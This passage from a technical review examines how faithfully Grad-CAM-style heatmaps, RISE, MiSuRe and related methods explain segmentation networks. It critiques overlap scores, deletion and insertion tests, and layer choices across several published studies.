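They illustrate the conflict with integrated gradients, which averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input and assigns values that always add up to the difference in output between the two. Their function equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are larger. With zero as the baseline, the method gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ the values 10 and 6 at the point (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The order of importance reverses even though both totals are correct and the same linear formula applies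 at both points.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) examines whether explanations stay stable when the input or the network's parameters change slightly. It finds that Grad-CAM++ doesn't generally meet its four conditions, partly because the method's ReLUs and ratios can make the map change abruptly. One condition is ill-posed for heatmaps because it concerns redundant input features, so that part of the result reflects mismatched definitions more than a fault in the maps.

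Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite other checks, such as whether randomising the network's weights changes the map, and they grant that methods without conservativeness can still help people understand a network. Their objection is strongest when a user reads the map's values as amounts, as in a comparison of two networks. For someone who only wants to know which regions mattered, the loss of position under averaging is the more serious fault, and a correct total doesn't restore that information.

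## Visual comparisons and overlap with the labelled object

When researchers introduced class activation maps for segmentation networks, they supported them mainly with pictures. A typical figure shows an image, the network's segmentation and two or more heatmaps, and readers judge which heatmap makes more sense. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, cites earlier work showing that visual inspection can't establish whether a map is faithful.

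### The pictures behind the three main methods

In 2020, Vinogradova and colleagues published two heatmaps from the bottleneck of a U-Net trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. One explains a single pixel of the class "flat", which covers surfaces such as road. It mostly marks other flat pixels, and they describe it as plausible. But Seg-Grad-CAM's averaging would tend to highlight flat surfaces across the scene whether or not they affected that pixel, so the averaging may be why the map looks right. The other heatmap is the one for "sky" that peaks on a tree. The researchers called the results promising and left a quantitative test on a synthetic dataset for later.

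In 2023, Hasany and colleagues compared Seg-Grad-CAM with their own method, Seg-XRes-CAM, on three networks. They applied DeepLabV3, a convolutional network, to everyday photographs. For abdominal CT scans, they used a U-Net and UNETR, which has a transformer encoder instead of a convolutional one. The targets were small, such as a point on the leftmost car in a street or a patch of the liver. The Seg-Grad-CAM maps showed little relation to the target, while the Seg-XRes-CAM maps were more concentrated around it.

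Rheude and colleagues compared Seg-Grad-CAM with their Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM on cars in Cityscapes, a wisdom tooth in a dental X-ray, and a kidney and a tumour in CT scans. For the cars, Seg-Grad-CAM also highlighted sky, trees and parts of the street, while Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM highlighted only pixels related to cars. The methods differed more in the medical images, where the researchers found the Seg-Grad-CAM maps unusable and the new maps accurate, in the sense of close to the segmented object, for the tooth and the tumour. They report no quantitative test of the maps and concede that their method can't explain every segmentation.

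That standard conflicts with one of their reasons for wanting the maps: something other than the tumour might trigger a tumour prediction. If it did, a faithful map would highlight that other thing and look less accurate than a map that stayed on the tumour. The algebra of averaging gives a better reason to distrust the highlighted sky and trees.

Visual comparisons can still reveal some failures. A map that is blank, or that covers the whole image for every target, is useless. A user can also change the target region and see whether the map changes. If two targets depend on different parts of the image, the same map can't be right for both, even if we don't know what the network used for either. The comparison by Hasany and colleagues is useful for this reason, although it uses only a handful of images.

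### Two readings of the sky map

When a map highlights the surroundings of an object, the network may have used them as context, or the map may be wrong. Either could explain why the sky map highlights the tree. Vinogradova and colleagues lean towards context. This is possible because treetops in street scenes often have sky behind them, so a network could learn to treat a bright area next to branches as sky.

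Alternatively, the method may have produced the highlight. Suppose one channel responds to fine branches against a bright background. Its gradients might be positive at a few positions along the edge of the sky, which would give the channel a positive average weight. Seg-Grad-CAM would then highlight every area where the channel is active, most strongly in the middle of the tree, even if nothing there affected the sky prediction. The target region also included the tree's own pixels, which alone could explain the highlight.

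To separate these readings, one could erase the tree, fill the gap with something neutral such as a plain wall, and run the network again, much as Shetty and colleagues did with cars. One could then compare the sky logits before and after, only at the pixels the network originally labelled as sky, and repeat the test with a patch of the same size that the map had left dark.

| Result of erasing the tree | Likely explanation |
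|---|---|
| Sky logits fall at the sky pixels, more than for the dark patch | The network used the tree as context |
| Sky logits change only where the tree stood | The highlight came from the choice of target region |
| Sky logits hardly change anywhere | The highlight came from the method |

The filling could itself affect the sky logits, so the experiment would need several kinds of filling. For a map that stays on the object, the experiment would instead alter the surroundings and check whether the object's logits stay the same.

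### RISE as a reference

Hasany and colleagues compared both methods with RISE so as not to rely only on their own impression. RISE hides random parts of the image and needs no gradients or feature maps. *RISE* (2018) introduced it for classifiers. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), it makes a mask by dropping each cell of a coarse grid with a fixed probability, enlarging the grid to the size of the image and shifting it by a small random amount. Multiplying the image by this mask darkens the dropped areas.

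For a segmentation network, each masked image gets a score $D$, the Dice overlap between the new prediction for the target and the original one. With $x$ for the image, $m$ for a random mask and $m_i$ for its value at pixel $i$, the importance of that pixel is

$$a_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[D(x \odot m)\, m_i\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[m_i\right]}$$

If the masks contained only zeros and ones, this would be the average Dice over all masks that leave pixel $i$ visible. Hasany and colleagues warn that too few masks tend to produce spurious highlights.

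The RISE maps agreed more with Seg-XRes-CAM than with Seg-Grad-CAM. This is some evidence in favour of Seg-XRes-CAM, because RISE measures real changes in the output. But the agreement was judged by eye, and some of it was expected. A network can rarely label a region that a mask has hidden, so a RISE map will nearly always be bright on the target. Seg-XRes-CAM with small windows also stays near the target by design. Two methods that favour the target will agree about location even if one of them misses context that the network used.

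### Keeping only the highlighted region

Hasany and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted region is enough for the network to repeat its prediction. They kept the pixels where the map exceeded a threshold of 0.2, blanked out the rest, and ran the network on the result. They recorded the new prediction's Dice overlap with the original inside the target, and the share of the image they had kept. A map does well on this test if it gives a high overlap from a small region.

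The researchers compared maximum and mean pooling in Seg-XRes-CAM on two photographs, targeting one woman in a group and a bird. Maximum pooling kept more of the image and reached a higher Dice, while mean pooling could fail completely for the bird. They conclude that maximum pooling tends to give more reliable explanations. These results don't justify that conclusion, because keeping more of the image can itself raise the Dice, and keeping all of it would give a perfect score of 1. A fair comparison would adjust the thresholds until both versions kept the same number of pixels.

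Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024) ran a larger version of the test in *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation*. They divided the number of kept pixels by the number in the segmented object, so a ratio of 4 means that the kept region is four times as large as the object. They tried two thresholds each for Seg-Grad-CAM and RISE, and the table gives results for the stricter threshold for each method (0.1 and 0.4, respectively). MiSuRe, their own method, needs no threshold. The triangle images are artificial scenes in which the network has to segment only three objects arranged in a triangle, and TransUNet is a U-Net that includes a transformer.

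| Images and network | Seg-Grad-CAM: Dice, ratio | RISE: Dice, ratio | MiSuRe: Dice, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, U-Net | 0.55, 16.9 | 0.98, 5.8 | 0.97, 0.63 |
| CT scans, U-Net | 0.35, 204 | 0.66, 121 | 0.80, 11.4 |
| CT scans, TransUNet | 0.08, 75 | 0.60, 118 | 0.78, 12.6 |
| Photographs, DeepLabV3 | 0.63, 4.1 | 0.64, 3.0 | 0.81, 0.22 |

The average ratios for the scans are very high because small organs dominate them. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a region can be 204 times as large as an object only if the object has fewer than 246 pixels.

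In three of the four rows, Seg-Grad-CAM kept more pixels than RISE but preserved less of the prediction, so its maps must often have left out pixels the network needed. This is the best quantitative evidence in these papers that Seg-Grad-CAM can fail badly at the bottleneck. On everyday photographs, Seg-Grad-CAM did nearly as well as RISE.

MiSuRe's lead means less because the method optimises the same two quantities that the table reports. It starts from the predicted mask, blanks out everything else, and expands the mask until the Dice overlap reaches about 0.9. It then prunes the region, optimising for a high Dice and a small region. RISE also uses Dice to set its weights, so Seg-Grad-CAM is the only one of the three methods that doesn't use Dice.

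The test can also pass a map that merely repeats the prediction, whatever the network relied on in the full image. This happens whenever the predicted mask passes without any expansion. Blanking out everything outside the mask also draws the object's outline, which may help the network find its shape. MiSuRe's maps for photographs mostly highlight contours. Hasany and colleagues suggest that the networks rely on these contours, though they say this needs further experiments. The edge of the cut-out might contribute to the highlighting.

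Smaller objects generally needed more expansion in both the scans and the photographs. This suggests that the network needs context for them, but another possible explanation is that its training images contain nothing like a small object surrounded by a large blank area. Even if the network passed the test without any expansion, that would show only that the region is sufficient. A network that can recognise a car from its body alone may still rely on the road when the road is visible.

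### Overlap as a measure

It is easier to measure how well a map fits the labelled object. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two classifiers of gastrointestinal images, uses three such measures. The pointing game counts how often the map's highest value lies inside the lesion. The energy measure is the share of the map's total value that falls inside it:

$$E = \frac{\sum (A \odot G)}{\sum A}$$

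where $A$ is the map, with no negative values, and $G$ is the lesion mask. The third measure is the IoU of the lesion and the highest-ranked 20% of the map.

Lesion size affects the energy score, the pointing game and the IoU. A uniform map has an energy score equal to the lesion's share of the image, so a score of 0.3 is no better than a uniform map's if the lesion covers 30% of the image. A point chosen at random has the same 30% chance of a hit in the pointing game. If the lesion covers 5% of the image and the highlighted region covers 20%, the IoU can't exceed 0.25, even if the map is perfectly centred. Even when corrected for size, overlap measures only plausibility.

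Researchers nevertheless use such scores as evidence of faithfulness. In *PEFT-MedSAM*, Channa, Khan and colleagues (2026) computed Grad-CAM maps from the decoder of a U-Net that outlines skin lesions. The map's peak lay inside the lesion in 510 of 519 images (98.27%). They call this objective evidence of faithfulness and conclude that the network consistently attends to the lesion rather than to hair, gel or ruler marks.

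The score doesn't support that conclusion. It depends on only one pixel per map, regardless of what else the map highlights, and a peak on a hair that crosses the lesion counts as a hit. The U-Net also segments lesions fairly well, with a Dice of 0.87, so a decoder map that only reproduced its output would score highly too. It would be useful to measure how often the pixel with the highest lesion logit falls inside the lesion. If that figure were also near 98%, the map would have added nothing.

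Channa and colleagues also explain away their unfavourable results. Most of the nine misses involved very small lesions, and they attribute these to a limitation of the pointing game. The paper proposes a fine-tuned transformer with a Dice of 0.94, but its maps explain only the baseline U-Net. In initial experiments, the transformer scored much lower on the pointing game. They attribute this, perhaps correctly, to the way transformers spread attention across the image.

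### A heatmap as a clinical argument

Asare, Nguyen and Bagci (2025), in *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis*, trained a U-Net to outline polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They used 1,000 endoscopic images and reached a mean Dice of 0.89. They conclude from their Grad-CAM maps that the network "focuses strictly on the polyp region" and not on nearby folds or artifacts. They offer the maps to clinicians as a visual check on the network.

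Their evidence is a single figure of example heatmaps, all computed from the final decoder features with the predicted mask as the target region. By their description, only a 1×1 convolution follows those features. Each channel's average gradient is then proportional to its weight in that convolution, so the Grad-CAM map is the polyp logits, shifted and rescaled, with negative values set to zero. The map would look the same even if the network had found the polyp by the folds around it. In the crack-tip study, maps from the same part of a U-Net were uninformative because activity was sparse and the features varied little from one another.

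The claim about folds could still be true, but these maps don't support it. Asare and colleagues would need to alter the folds and show that the polyp logits hardly change. They also write that their choice of target ensures that the map highlights regions contributing to the polyp rather than background artifacts. If the method was set up to exclude the background, the background's absence from the map is not a finding about the network.

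Taremi, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) chose their layers better in *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model*. Their network segments brain tumours in MRI scans, and they show maps from the bottleneck and two decoder blocks. They wanted to know whether the network relies on reasonable anatomy or on spurious correlations, and report that it focuses on "diagnostically relevant tumor regions". The evidence again consists of heatmap figures. The lack of a visible shortcut is reassuring only if the maps would have revealed one, and the paper doesn't test them on a network with a known shortcut.

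## Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests change the image and run the network again, whereas overlap scores only compare a map with a label. A deletion test blanks out the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the network's score for the target falls. An insertion test starts from a blank image, restores the same pixels and measures how far the score rises. Hasany and colleagues ran an insertion test at a single threshold when they kept only the highlighted part of an image.

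### From a ranking of pixels to a score

Researchers designed both tests for classifiers. For a segmentation network, the tester first fixes the class $c$ and the target region $M$, and keeps them the same throughout. The tester then ranks the image's pixels by their value in the map, blanks out the top fraction $q$ and runs the network on the altered image $x_q$. One natural score is the average probability of the class over the target region:

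$$D(q) = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} p_{ij}^c(x_q)$$

Repeating this for larger and larger fractions gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) reduces it to one number. With steps $q_0 = 0, q_1, \dots, q_N = 1$, the area is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} (q_n - q_{n-1}) \, \frac{D(q_{n-1}) + D(q_n)}{2}$$

A low deletion AUC is good because it means the score collapsed early. The insertion test uses the same formula but restores the pixels in order, so a high AUC is good.

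In this invented example, a network gives a car an average probability of 0.9, and we test a narrow map and a broad one in steps of 25%.

| Map and test | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, deletion | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Broad, deletion | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.51 |
| Narrow, insertion | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Broad, insertion | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

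The narrow map does better on deletion and the broad map does better on insertion. This can easily happen if the network needs to see both the wheels and the body to recognise a car. Blanking out the wheels is then enough to prevent recognition, so a map that ranks the wheels first does well on deletion. Restoring only the wheels isn't enough for the network to recognise the car again, so a map that ranks some of each part highly does better on insertion. If either part is enough by itself, the narrow map does better on insertion because restoring the wheels is sufficient, and the broad map does better on deletion because both parts have to be removed.

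For a random ranking of the pixels, insertion AUC minus deletion AUC is about zero, provided that both tests cover the full range and use the same filling. Deleting a random quarter of the pixels gives the same kind of image as restoring a random three quarters, so the two curves are mirror images on average. In the table, the difference is 0.35 for the narrow map and 0.15 for the broad one, so both maps rank pixels better than chance.

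Only the order of the pixels affects the result, as DEEL's software documentation notes for its insertion metric. Neither test can therefore check conservativeness, because doubling or squaring a map's positive values does not change the order. The documentation also warns against taking absolute values before the test when a map has negative values, since that would move strong evidence against the class to the top of the ranking. Maps that end in a ReLU may be zero over most of the image, which makes the order among those pixels arbitrary.

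DEEL adds that the score can change drastically with the number of steps and the largest share of the image altered. Scores for small targets are especially sensitive to these settings. In a crack-tip image of 256 by 256 pixels, a step of 1% blanks out 655 pixels, about 26 times the area of a 5 by 5 prediction. If a map ranks the whole tip in its top 1%, the first step removes the tip regardless of how the map orders those pixels.

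The AUC also depends on where the curve starts. A network that gives the car a probability of 0.6 will tend to have a lower deletion AUC than one that gives it 0.9, even if the two maps are equally good. To compare networks, the tester should at least divide each curve by its starting value.

### Four methods on everyday photographs

In March 2026, Sakib and colleagues published a benchmark of four methods on Pascal VOC and SBD, two collections of everyday photographs with labelled objects. They used three pretrained networks, DeepLabV3, FCN and LRASPP, none of which is a U-Net. Two of the methods weight feature maps by gradients, one averaging the gradients over each channel and the other applying them elementwise. The third, region masking, hides regions of the image one at a time and records how the output changes. The fourth is their own Dual-Evidence Attribution (DEA), which combines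 gradients with the results of region masking. DEA raises the map's values where the two agree and relies on the masking results where the gradients are unstable.

The benchmark occludes the top 20% of pixels instead of tracing a full curve. The target deletion drop is the resulting fall in the target's score. The off-target drop is the absolute change in the score outside the target, and Sakib and colleagues count a smaller change as better. The insertion gain is the rise in the score when the top-ranked pixels are restored. Stability is how little the map changes when the image changes slightly.

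Region masking did best on deletion, with a drop of at least 0.453 on SBD and 0.522 on Pascal VOC. The weakest method's drop was no more than 0.223 and 0.287. Elementwise gradients were the most stable, with a stability of at least 0.978 on both collections, while the least stable method scored below 0.83. On insertion, the order was very different:

| Method | Insertion gain, SBD | Insertion gain, Pascal VOC |
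|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradients | 0.281 ± 0.196 | 0.123 ± 0.094 |
| Elementwise gradients | 0.226 ± 0.199 | 0.060 ± 0.009 |
| DEA | 0.114 ± 0.047 | 0.074 ± 0.017 |
| Region masking | 0.097 ± 0.037 | 0.031 ± 0.013 |

Region masking ranks last on the insertion test, and averaged gradients rank first despite their known loss of position. Sakib and colleagues explain that broader maps score higher on insertion even when they are less selective under deletion. This is plausible, since a network may recognise more from pixels scattered across the whole object and its surroundings than from one decisive part. But it means that no single method is the most faithful on this benchmark. Using the insertion test alone would have led to a recommendation of averaged gradients, the method there is most reason to distrust on algebraic grounds.

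Region masking also has an advantage in the deletion test because both the method and the test hide parts of the image and record the network's response. DEA consistently beat the gradient-only methods on deletion, but it also includes masking results. A test that changes the image differently, such as by replacing objects with generated background, would better show whether these maps predict the network's behavior in general.

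On Pascal VOC, elementwise gradients had an average off-target drop of 0.982, with a standard deviation of 1.228 across runs. The average was high mainly because of DeepLabV3, where the drop was about 2.565 with both random seeds, compared with about 0.265 for FCN and 0.116 for LRASPP. Without DeepLabV3, the average would be 0.19. Sakib and colleagues rightly treat the outlier as specific to DeepLabV3.

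The averages also rest on little independent evidence. The Pascal VOC figures come from six runs, but changing the seed hardly affected this measure, so there are in effect three observations, one for each network. The SBD figures come from eleven runs, which can't divide evenly among three networks, so some networks count more than others. Sakib and colleagues report no significance tests. On SBD, averaged gradients beat elementwise gradients by 0.055 on insertion, but both standard deviations are close to 0.2. The gap could still be consistent, because both methods explained the same networks, but checking this would require comparing the methods within each network.

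### Seven variants on one crack-tip network

*Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* reaches a different ranking. It needed one method for attention-guided training, in which the loss rewards maps that match a chosen pattern, so it compared its seven CAM variants on a single trained U-Net. The comparison uses four criteria from earlier work on evaluating explanations:

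| Criterion | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Faithfulness to the network |
| Completeness | How much of the network's behaviour the map accounts for |
| Continuity | Whether small changes in the input lead to small changes in the map |
| Compactness | The size of the highlighted region |

All four measures obscure parts of the input data. The gradient-based variants were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Grad-CAM+ (which uses only positive gradients) and elementwise weighting. They did significantly better on correctness, completeness and compactness than Score-CAM, Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM, and about equally well on continuity. Grad-CAM+ and Grad-CAM++ had strong results overall, and Score-CAM appeared unsuitable for the task.

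In the benchmark by Sakib and colleagues, region masking, which alters the image, did better than gradient-based methods on deletion, while here Score-CAM, which also alters the image, did worse than them. The two results are compatible because region masking measures the effect of each location, whereas Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure the effect of a whole channel and then apply one weight across the entire grid. Eigen-CAM was likely to do badly because it ignores the score that the map is supposed to explain.

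The crack-tip data may put Score-CAM at a further disadvantage. The network's input is a displacement field, which records how far each point on a metal surface has moved under load. A crack appears in the field as a jump, because its two sides move apart. Multiplying the field by a mask can create new jumps at the mask's edges, which the network might detect as cracks. Score-CAM's weights would then partly reflect these false cracks. False cracks could also affect the correctness measure, depending on how it obscures the data.

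Of the four criteria, compactness is the least related to faithfulness. If a network uses the stress over a wide area around the crack tip, a faithful map has to cover that area, but rewarding compactness would favour a map that shows only the tip. Continuity is desirable but not sufficient, because a map that never changes is perfectly continuous without explaining anything.

The crack-tip study sensibly limits its conclusions to this network and this task. It also reports that the choice of layers and score changes the map even within one method, so a comparison using other layers might rank the seven variants differently. The averaging error that affects Grad-CAM could also matter more in images with several objects than in those with one crack tip.

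### Overlap and deletion on foot ulcers

In *TransUNet-GradCAM*, Asare, Sagoe and colleagues (2025) ran both overlap and deletion tests on a network that outlines diabetic foot ulcers in photographs, which helps show whether the two tests favour the same maps. The network is a U-Net with a transformer at its bottleneck. The transformer divides the bottleneck's grid into 576 positions and uses attention weights to set how much each position draws on every other. Attention rollout combines these weights across the transformer's layers into a map without using gradients. The researchers compared rollout with Grad-CAM on 200 images, with separate areas under the curve for 50 of them.

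| Measure | Grad-CAM | Attention rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the map's total inside the wound | 0.871 | 0.102 |
| Images with the map's peak inside the wound | 95.9% | 86.6% |
| IoU of the thresholded map and the wound | 0.011 | 0.053 |
| Insertion minus deletion, 200 images | −0.116 | −0.069 |
| Deletion AUC, 50 images | 0.0203 | 0.0184 |
| Insertion AUC, 50 images | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |

Grad-CAM matched the wound better on two of the three overlap measures, but Asare and colleagues conclude that attention rollout was significantly more faithful. If they are right, a clinician would probably find the less faithful map more convincing.

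The definition of the faithfulness score is odd, however. The researchers write that a value closer to zero indicates a more faithful map, but insertion minus deletion should be as high as possible, because a good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. By their rule, a random ranking would look nearly perfect, and an excellent map with a score of 0.5 would look worse than either of these two. The note to their table adds "(or lower)", which would reverse the ranking, since −0.116 is lower than −0.069. Attention rollout still comes out ahead under the usual rule that higher is better.

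Both scores are negative, which is a larger problem. If the tests covered the full range of pixels with the same filling, both methods did worse than a random ranking would on average. If the tests altered only the most highly ranked pixels, negative scores are expected even from a good map, because deletion then starts from an almost complete image and insertion from an almost empty one. The researchers' description fits either case, and they don't report a score for a random ranking, which would show which one applies.

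The results for 50 images add to the doubt. Subtracting the two areas gives −0.0102 for Grad-CAM and −0.0083 for attention rollout, about a tenth of the scores for 200 images. A random sample of 50 would be unlikely to differ so much, so the two sets of scores may be on different scales.

The measured effect is small, as Asare and colleagues acknowledge. The mean difference is 0.15 standard deviations, and if the differences are roughly normal, attention rollout would score better on only about 56% of images. The p-value was 0.058 with 50 images, and they report needing 200 to reach significance, at 0.038. Rerunning a test with more data after it narrowly misses significance raises the chance of a false positive above the nominal 5%.

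They attribute the result to the network's design. Grad-CAM uses convolutional activations and may miss what the transformer does, while attention rollout uses the transformer's attention weights. But the network's Dice score was 0.808 when they trained it without the transformer and 0.804 with it. The difference was not significant, so the task evidently doesn't require a transformer. A network that has one may still use it, but attention rollout also leaves out the skip connections.

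### Images unlike any in training

All these results depend on how the network responds to images with parts missing. A photograph with black patches is unlike anything in most training sets, so the score may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because evidence was removed. The shape of the holes may matter too. A map of scattered dots makes many small holes, which have more total edge than one large hole of the same area. If the extra edge disrupts the network more, the deletion test will favor scattered maps.

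The choice of replacement pixels can change which method scores best. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested classifiers that recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. When they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with zeros, a small transformer explained by attention rollout had a deletion AUC of 0.211, while three other networks explained by Grad-CAM had values between 0.432 and 0.525. When they used a blurred version of the image instead of zeros, the order reversed.

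Jia and colleagues conclude that faithfulness belongs to the combination of a network, an explanation method and a way of altering the image, not to the method alone. This goes a little far, because what the network relied on in the original image doesn't depend on the filling a tester later chooses. But their result does show that the measured ranking can be a product of the filling. In their wafer maps, black stands for the background, so zero probably isn't a neutral value, and the network may treat a zero as a missing chip.

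They also applied RISE to all four networks and got a deletion AUC of about 0.1 on each, better than any other method. RISE has the same advantage on this test as region masking.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough answer in 2018 with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They use an explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image of a classifier. They replace the top-ranked share, such as 30%, with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this for several shares and compare the results with those from a random ranking. The new network has trained on images with such patches, so its accuracy no longer falls just because they are unfamiliar. If it falls more than under random removal, the missing pixels must have held information that the remaining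 ones don't.

However, the maps explain the original network, not the new one. Suppose the original network uses cars to recognise road, and a faithful map ranks the cars first. A new network trained on images without those cars may learn to recognise asphalt by its texture and do just as well. ROAR would count the cars as unimportant, although the original network relied on them. ROAR therefore measures how much information the pixels hold for the task, which can differ from how much a particular network relies on them.

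Segmentation makes this worse because the shape of the removed region can reveal the label. If a map traces a car closely, removing those pixels leaves a car-shaped patch, which the retrained network can learn to label as a car. Its IoU might stay high even with every car pixel removed, so a good map would score poorly. Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Testing four methods at five shares of removed pixels, with three repeats each, would require training 60 networks.

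A compromise that needs less computation is to train the network once on images with random patches blanked out, so that it has already processed such images before testing. The foot ulcer network had some of this protection because its training images included random blanked patches to make it more robust. This training makes errors caused by the blanking itself less likely, though the patches that a heatmap selects may differ in size and shape from those in training.

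*Faithfulness Under the Distribution* keeps the original network and fills the masked regions using a diffusion model, a type of network that generates realistic images. The altered images look more natural, without obvious holes, but in a segmentation test the diffusion model may put back what the tester removed. If a door is missing from a car, the most realistic filling is another door. The segmentation score would then hardly change, even if the original network had relied heavily on the first door. Shetty and colleagues reduced this risk by erasing whole objects and filling the space with background.

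### Removing the object that the network should segment

Deletion tests have a problem specific to segmentation, even when the deleted pixels are filled in perfectly. If we blank out a car, the car score at those pixels should fall whatever the network relied on, because there is no car left to label. The network's own predicted mask, used as a heatmap, would therefore do very well on a deletion test, and so would a map that merely copies the output. Such copying is the failure that testers most need to detect in late decoder layers.

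Occluding a fixed share of the image makes the test even less sensitive. If a car covers 10% of a photograph and the tester occludes 20%, the whole car is hidden for every map that ranks its pixels first. The order in which a map ranks the wheels, windows and doors then has no effect on the result, and two such maps can differ only in which pixels outside the car are occluded.

A test that rewards maps for including the car's pixels isn't wrong, since those pixels do matter to the label, but it is too easy. Testers could also score the predicted mask as a baseline, alongside the random ranking, because a map that does no better than the mask adds no information beyond the segmentation itself.

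Another option is to rank and delete only the pixels inside the target. If the steps are small, this can show whether the network depends more on a car's wheels than on its roof. But it can't show whether the network relies on context outside the target. In the street scenes of Shetty and colleagues, a test confined to the road's pixels would leave every car in place, so a map that included the cars would get the same score as one that left them out.

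Measuring the effect outside the target can penalise a faithful map. If a network uses cars to recognise road, a faithful map for "road" ranks the cars highly. Occluding the cars lowers the road score, as it should, but it also changes the scores where the cars stood, which increases the off-target drop. If a lower off-target drop counts as better, a map that gives the cars a low rank can do better on this measure than the faithful one.

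Sakib and colleagues describe a failure of this kind in their own method. Textured regions that often appear with the object can become bright in the map when masking them repeatedly produces a response. They present this as unwanted emphasis outside the target. But if masking a region changes the target's score, the region affects the network, at least under masking, so the bright area may correctly show that the network uses context.

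The off-target drop is still worth measuring, as long as it isn't automatically counted against the map. If occluding a few pixels lowers the scores across the whole image, the network is probably breaking down on an unnatural input, and the drop inside the target means little. The off-target drop also helps show whether a map is specific to one object, which matters to someone who wants to know why the network separated two adjacent cars.

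A more direct test for context would leave the target untouched and rank only the pixels outside it. Suppose the network gives the road an average probability of 0.9. Blanking out the highest-ranked 5% of the outside pixels lowers it to 0.6, while blanking out low-ranked patches of the same size and shape, equally close to the road, lowers it to 0.85. The smaller drop suggests that blanking itself lowers the probability by about 0.05, so the other 0.25 of the larger drop probably comes from lost context. Because the road stays fully visible, a map can't pass this test by copying the predicted mask.

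## Comparisons that vary the layer or the smoothing

Most deletion tests compare whole methods, which differ in several ways at once. To find out whether combining layers or smoothing gradients makes a map more faithful, researchers need to keep the network fixed and change only the layers or the smoothing. Several groups have done this or something close to it, but they measured different things:

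| Source | Network | What changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinogradova and colleagues | U-Net | Layer | Appearance |
| Rheude and colleagues | U-Net | Layer | Appearance |
| The crack-tip study | U-Net | Layers and sets of layers | Appearance |
| Spagnolo and colleagues | U-Net | How gradients combine over a lesion | Appearance and size of values |
| Dong and colleagues | Classifier | Layers, sets of layers, gradient threshold | Overlap with labels |
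| Hooker and colleagues | Classifier | Smoothing | Accuracy after removal and retraining |
| Dekdegue and colleagues | Classifier | Filter on the map | Faithfulness, by masking the image |

The comparisons on segmentation networks are based mainly on how the maps look. The two comparisons that come closer to testing faithfulness used classifiers, and none of the seven measured whether changing the layers or the smoothing made the maps more stable.

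### Single layers of a U-Net

Vinogradova and colleagues saw edge-like structures in maps from the first layers of their street-scene U-Net, as they expected from earlier research. They called the bottleneck more informative than the late decoder layers, but published pictures only for the bottleneck and left a systematic comparison of layers for later.

"Informative" here describes a viewer's impression. An edge-like map may accurately describe an early layer, since a layer that detects edges can only contribute to the score through edges. Late decoder maps are expected to resemble the output mask, because the activations there are already almost class scores. Neither observation shows which layer's map best predicts how the network would respond to a change in the image.

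Rheude and colleagues show Seg-Grad-CAM and Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM side by side at every encoder and decoder level of a U-Net, which is useful because the two weighting rules may respond differently to depth. Each Seg-Grad-CAM weight is an average that covers far more positions in a shallow layer than at the bottleneck, so the method's shallow maps may look poor because of the averaging rather than the layer. But the comparison covers only one class in one photograph from the Cityscapes test set. That set has no public labels, so they could not have measured even the overlap with the true mask.

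The choice of layer can also determine a result in advance. Spagnolo and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM++ to explain one brain lesion at a time, with a separate weight for each position. They describe the method using activations from the network's last layer. They report that distant voxels did not appear to affect the prediction and that the maps stayed near zero on neighbouring lesions. If only a 1×1 convolution follows that layer, as in a standard U-Net, the map must be blank on neighbouring lesions even if the network used them. Their SmoothGrad maps showed the same pattern and are much better evidence for it, because they use gradients traced back to the input.

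### How the crack-tip study chose its layers

*Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* divides its U-Net into four encoder blocks, a bottleneck and four decoder blocks. Its researchers tried several layers, CAM variants and scores, then focused on the encoder and bottleneck after what they call preliminary qualitative evaluations and discussions. They argue that early encoder layers preserve varied, detailed features and that deeper layers capture more abstract ones.

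These are sensible reasons for looking at several depths, but they don't show that the combined map is more faithful than a map from any single block. Neither the paper nor its appendices report a faithfulness test of one layer against several. The published comparison of seven CAM variants used encoder layers throughout, so it provides no evidence on whether to use one layer or several. Software from an earlier crack-tip project at the German Aerospace Center can plot a map for each layer and one for the whole network, but these plots only let the user compare how the maps look.

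The researchers could have compared each encoder block with the combination using a test they had already used. They added random noise to the pixels that a map ranked highest and measured how far the prediction's Dice overlap with the original fell. They adjusted the strength of the noise for each network until disturbing randomly chosen pixels lowered the overlap roughly in proportion to their number. This adjustment matters because noise that is too strong ruins the prediction at the first step for every map, while noise that is too weak hardly changes it for any.

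### Adding shallow layers to a classifier's maps

Dong and colleagues report the most detailed numbers on combining layers. They trained the classifier VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC with image-level labels, turned its heatmaps into masks with an automatic threshold, and compared the masks with the labelled objects. Their main score is the mean IoU over the classes (mIoU), given here in percent. Grad-CAM maps from the network's five stages, from shallowest to deepest, scored 10.13, 10.87, 11.68, 14.03 and 25.31.

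The effect of adding the shallow stages to the deepest one depended on how the method treated the gradients:

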